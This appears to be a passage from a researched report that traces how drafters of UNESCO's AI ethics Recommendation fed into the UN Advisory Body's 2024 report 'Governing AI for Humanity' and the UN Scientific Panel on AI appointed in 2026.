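At least four of the drafters joined the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which in 2024 proposed new international institutions to govern AI. They were Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, Yi Zeng and Amandeep Singh Gill. The body's final report cites the Recommendation and encourages countries to use UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, but UNESCO's place in the UN system probably explains this at least as much as the four drafters' membership does. None of the 12 known drafters is on the scientific panel that the Advisory Body proposed and the UN General Assembly appointed in 2026.

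### The UN Advisory Body

Secretary-General António Guterres convened the UN Advisory Body for 12 months from 26 October 2023. Its task was to analyse the international governance of AI and recommend improvements. The 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations.

The members served in a personal capacity, though many held senior posts elsewhere. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, formerly Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google's parent company. Other members worked for Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, or for the governments of Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

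The interim report, published in December 2023, set out five principles, including that AI governance should serve the public interest and be based on the UN Charter and international human rights law. It also listed functions that international institutions might perform, ordered by how much authority each would need, from monitoring new developments to holding states to agreed rules.

The members then held 18 in-depth discussions with more than 500 experts and received over 250 written submissions. The United Nations published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The members examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that only the G7 countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African Group, had joined none. They also found that UN agencies were responding to AI without an overall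 strategy, and that many countries lacked the skilled people, computing power and data to benefit from it.

They made seven proposals, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office under the Secretary-General. They considered an international AI agency with enforcement powers but decided against recommending one for the time being. Their consultations had not shown that one was needed, and governments showed little interest in an expensive new organisation.

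It is hard to tell what any one member contributed, because the report does not attribute proposals to individuals. It represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. The members also had research support, which Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a data scientist, coordinated, according to United Nations University's *Senior UNU-CPR Data Scientist Appointed Research Lead for New UN Advisory Body*.

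### The four drafters among the members

The official biographies of Ruttkamp-Bloem, Al-Abdulkarim and Zeng mention the AHEG. Gill's does not, although India Education Diary reported his appointment to it in 2020. None of the other 35 members is a known drafter, and their biographies don't mention the AHEG. But a biography can omit it, as Gill's does, and half of the drafters' names are still unconfirmed, so more than four members may have been drafters.

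Four of the 24 drafters are confirmed to have gone on to other international bodies. They make up a third of the 12 known drafters, but that share is misleadingly high because prominent people are easier to identify. Al-Abdulkarim, for example, is known to have been a drafter only from the biography that the UN published for the Advisory Body.

Unlike the other three, Gill was a UN official. Guterres had appointed him Envoy on Technology on 10 June 2022. He had also worked for the Secretary-General in 2018 and 2019, as executive director and co-lead of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, and before that he was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament. The Advisory Body grew out of a proposal in Guterres's 2020 roadmap for digital cooperation, and Gill would probably have had a seat on it even if he had never joined the AHEG.

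Gill's office also supplied some of the report's evidence. In May 2024 it surveyed 348 AI experts in 68 countries. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. That August it surveyed more than 120 experts about AI's benefits, which they expected to reach richer countries sooner. The office drew up the invitation list for the first survey partly from its own contacts and those of the Advisory Body, so the respondents were not a neutral sample of expert opinion. As head of the office, Gill probably had more practical influence on the report than an ordinary member.

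Less is known about what Al-Abdulkarim and Zeng did on the Advisory Body. Both already had international experience. Al-Abdulkarim, who has a doctorate in AI and law, had contributed to the G20's AI policy and worked with the OECD and ITU. Zeng belongs to a World Health Organization expert group on the ethics and governance of AI for health, and leads a network on military AI and arms control. The United Nations gives no dates for this work, so some of it may predate the AHEG.

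### Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem's later work

Ruttkamp-Bloem has the strongest continuing connection to the Recommendation. According to Engineering News, she was already a member of COMEST, UNESCO's ethics commission, when the AHEG elected her chair in 2020. She was COMEST's rapporteur by 2022, and the UN's biography of her for the Advisory Body lists her as COMEST's chair, so she probably took over in 2023 or early 2024. It is unclear how long she held the post.

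COMEST helps follow up the Recommendation, so as its chair Ruttkamp-Bloem had a formal position from which to follow the text she had helped write. It is less clear what COMEST did about AI under her.

Much of her other work concerns Africa. She has worked on AI ethics projects with the African Union's development agency and its human rights body, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. She also leads the AI ethics group at South Africa's Centre for AI Research and chairs a regional conference on AI research. Outside Africa, she belongs to the academic network of the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington. She also consults extensively for private companies on the ethics of new technologies, so not all of her advice is public.

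In her March 2023 lecture, she argued that companies could not be left to regulate themselves and that AI needed global regulation. Eighteen months later, the Advisory Body's members made a similar argument, complaining that compliance "often rests on voluntarism" and writing that AI could not be left to markets alone.

Their seven proposals were milder, since none would directly bind a company or a government. They noted that monitoring and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, which do not exist. Ruttkamp-Bloem may have agreed with this caution or accepted it as a compromise. Their criticism of self-regulation is not good evidence of her influence either, because Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO and many others had already made it.

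### How much of the Recommendation reached the final report

In its complaint about representation, the Advisory Body wrote that hardly any AI governance initiative was truly global in reach, apart from the Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. This slightly overstates the Recommendation's reach, because the United States was not a UNESCO member when governments negotiated the text and attended only as an observer, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021).

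Elsewhere, the report lists the Recommendation among ethical and policy documents from UN bodies, and among the non-binding commitments on which a policy dialogue could build. The members suggested that countries keep using the RAM to find out what they lack, so that a new network of training centres could help them fill the gaps.

They also wrote that no UN agency's mandate covers all of AI governance, and that UNESCO deals mainly with ministries of education, science and culture. This was one reason to put the new AI office under the Secretary-General rather than inside an existing agency.

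The table compares the seven proposals with the closest provisions of the Recommendation.

| Advisory Body's proposal | Closest provision in the Recommendation | UNESCO's part in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Support for research on AI ethics, but no panel | Staff to help support the panel |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Discussion of AI ethics in international forums | Its Global Forum as a further place for discussion |
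| AI standards exchange | International standards for measuring safety and transparency | One of the agencies to involve in a standards summit |
| Capacity development network | Sharing of expertise, data and infrastructure with poorer countries | The RAM, to identify gaps |
| Global fund for AI | Funding for cooperation on development, but no dedicated fund | None specified |
| Global AI data framework | A "digital commons" approach to data | None specified |
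| AI office in the UN Secretariat | None | Staff on loan, and joint leadership of a steering committee |

The two texts overlap most on help for poorer countries and on data. But the Recommendation mostly sets out what governments should do, while the Advisory Body was designing institutions for the UN. The panel and AI office it proposed have no real counterpart in the Recommendation, and its fund goes well beyond the Recommendation's general call for money. The members estimated that building AI capacity would cost between $350 million and $1 billion a year.

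The Advisory Body did not adopt some distinctive parts of the Recommendation. The Recommendation opposes using AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour. The Advisory Body listed mass surveillance as a risk in its expert survey but did not propose a ban. Its proposals also did not use the EIA, even though it wanted more agreement on how to evaluate AI systems.

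Both texts do oppose letting AI decide to kill. This could reflect the drafters' influence, since both Gill and Zeng had worked on arms control. But 120 states already supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Guterres had called for negotiators to finish one by 2026. The Advisory Body could easily have reached this position without the drafters.

UNESCO's material could also have reached the report by other routes. The report's list of UN documents, which includes the Recommendation, came from a February 2024 white paper. The UN's coordinating board had surveyed 57 UN bodies for that paper, and UNESCO was among the 44 that replied. The Advisory Body also included Virginia Dignum, who was on the implementation group but is not known to have been a drafter, and Rahaf Harfoush, a former consultant on UNESCO's work on AI and gender.

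Ideas had also passed from the wider UN system to the drafters. In July 2020 a UN committee approved a joint contribution to the AHEG's draft, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group*. UNESCO led the work, with help from ITU, the UN human rights office, the International Labour Organization and others. Some of what the two texts share may therefore have started there, before any of the drafters joined the Advisory Body.

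The suggestion to use the RAM is the best evidence of a link, because the tool is specific to UNESCO. Ruttkamp-Bloem would have been a natural person to propose it, having helped develop UNESCO's tools, but Dignum or UNESCO's staff could have done so just as easily.

### The UN Scientific Panel

The Advisory Body's first proposal was for an independent panel of 30 to 50 experts who would report every year on what AI can do, its risks, where scientists agree on technology trends and where more research is needed. Governments took up the idea almost immediately, committing to create the panel in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation they adopted in September 2024. OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits the Advisory Body's seven recommendations with inspiring the Compact.

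The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) on 26 August 2025, and Guterres opened a call for candidates that October. He announced his 40 choices on 4 February 2026. The General Assembly then appointed them for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD, an institute that reports on UN negotiations. The panel's size and three-year term both fall within the ranges the Advisory Body had suggested.

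The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. None of the 12 known drafters is on the list, but neither is anyone else from the Advisory Body, so we can infer little about the drafters in particular from their absence. The UN may have wanted new people, or former members may not have applied.

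The drafters' chances of selection were small in any case, because there were more than 2,600 candidates and no country has more than two members. South Africa's member is Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at Ruttkamp-Bloem's university, and China's are Haitao Song and Jian Wang. The panel's subject probably also hurt some drafters' chances, because most members are computer scientists or work in closely related fields. But the panel also includes Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna.

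UNESCO had more influence over the panel than its former drafters did. It reviewed the candidates with ITU and the UN's office for digital technologies, according to the United Nations. The Advisory Body had wanted UNESCO to support such a panel, but its report did not mention UNESCO screening the members.

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 in New York. Tony Oweke argued in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel could give governments a shared body of evidence, but only if it balanced independence, expertise and political legitimacy. Oweke had earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

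Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticizes the report for presenting a smooth consensus, with only a note that no member endorsed every point, when the panel's job includes documenting disagreement. The critique also calls for more detailed disclosure, but says it has no evidence that outside interests control the panel. The Advisory Body's own report had included almost the same note about endorsement.
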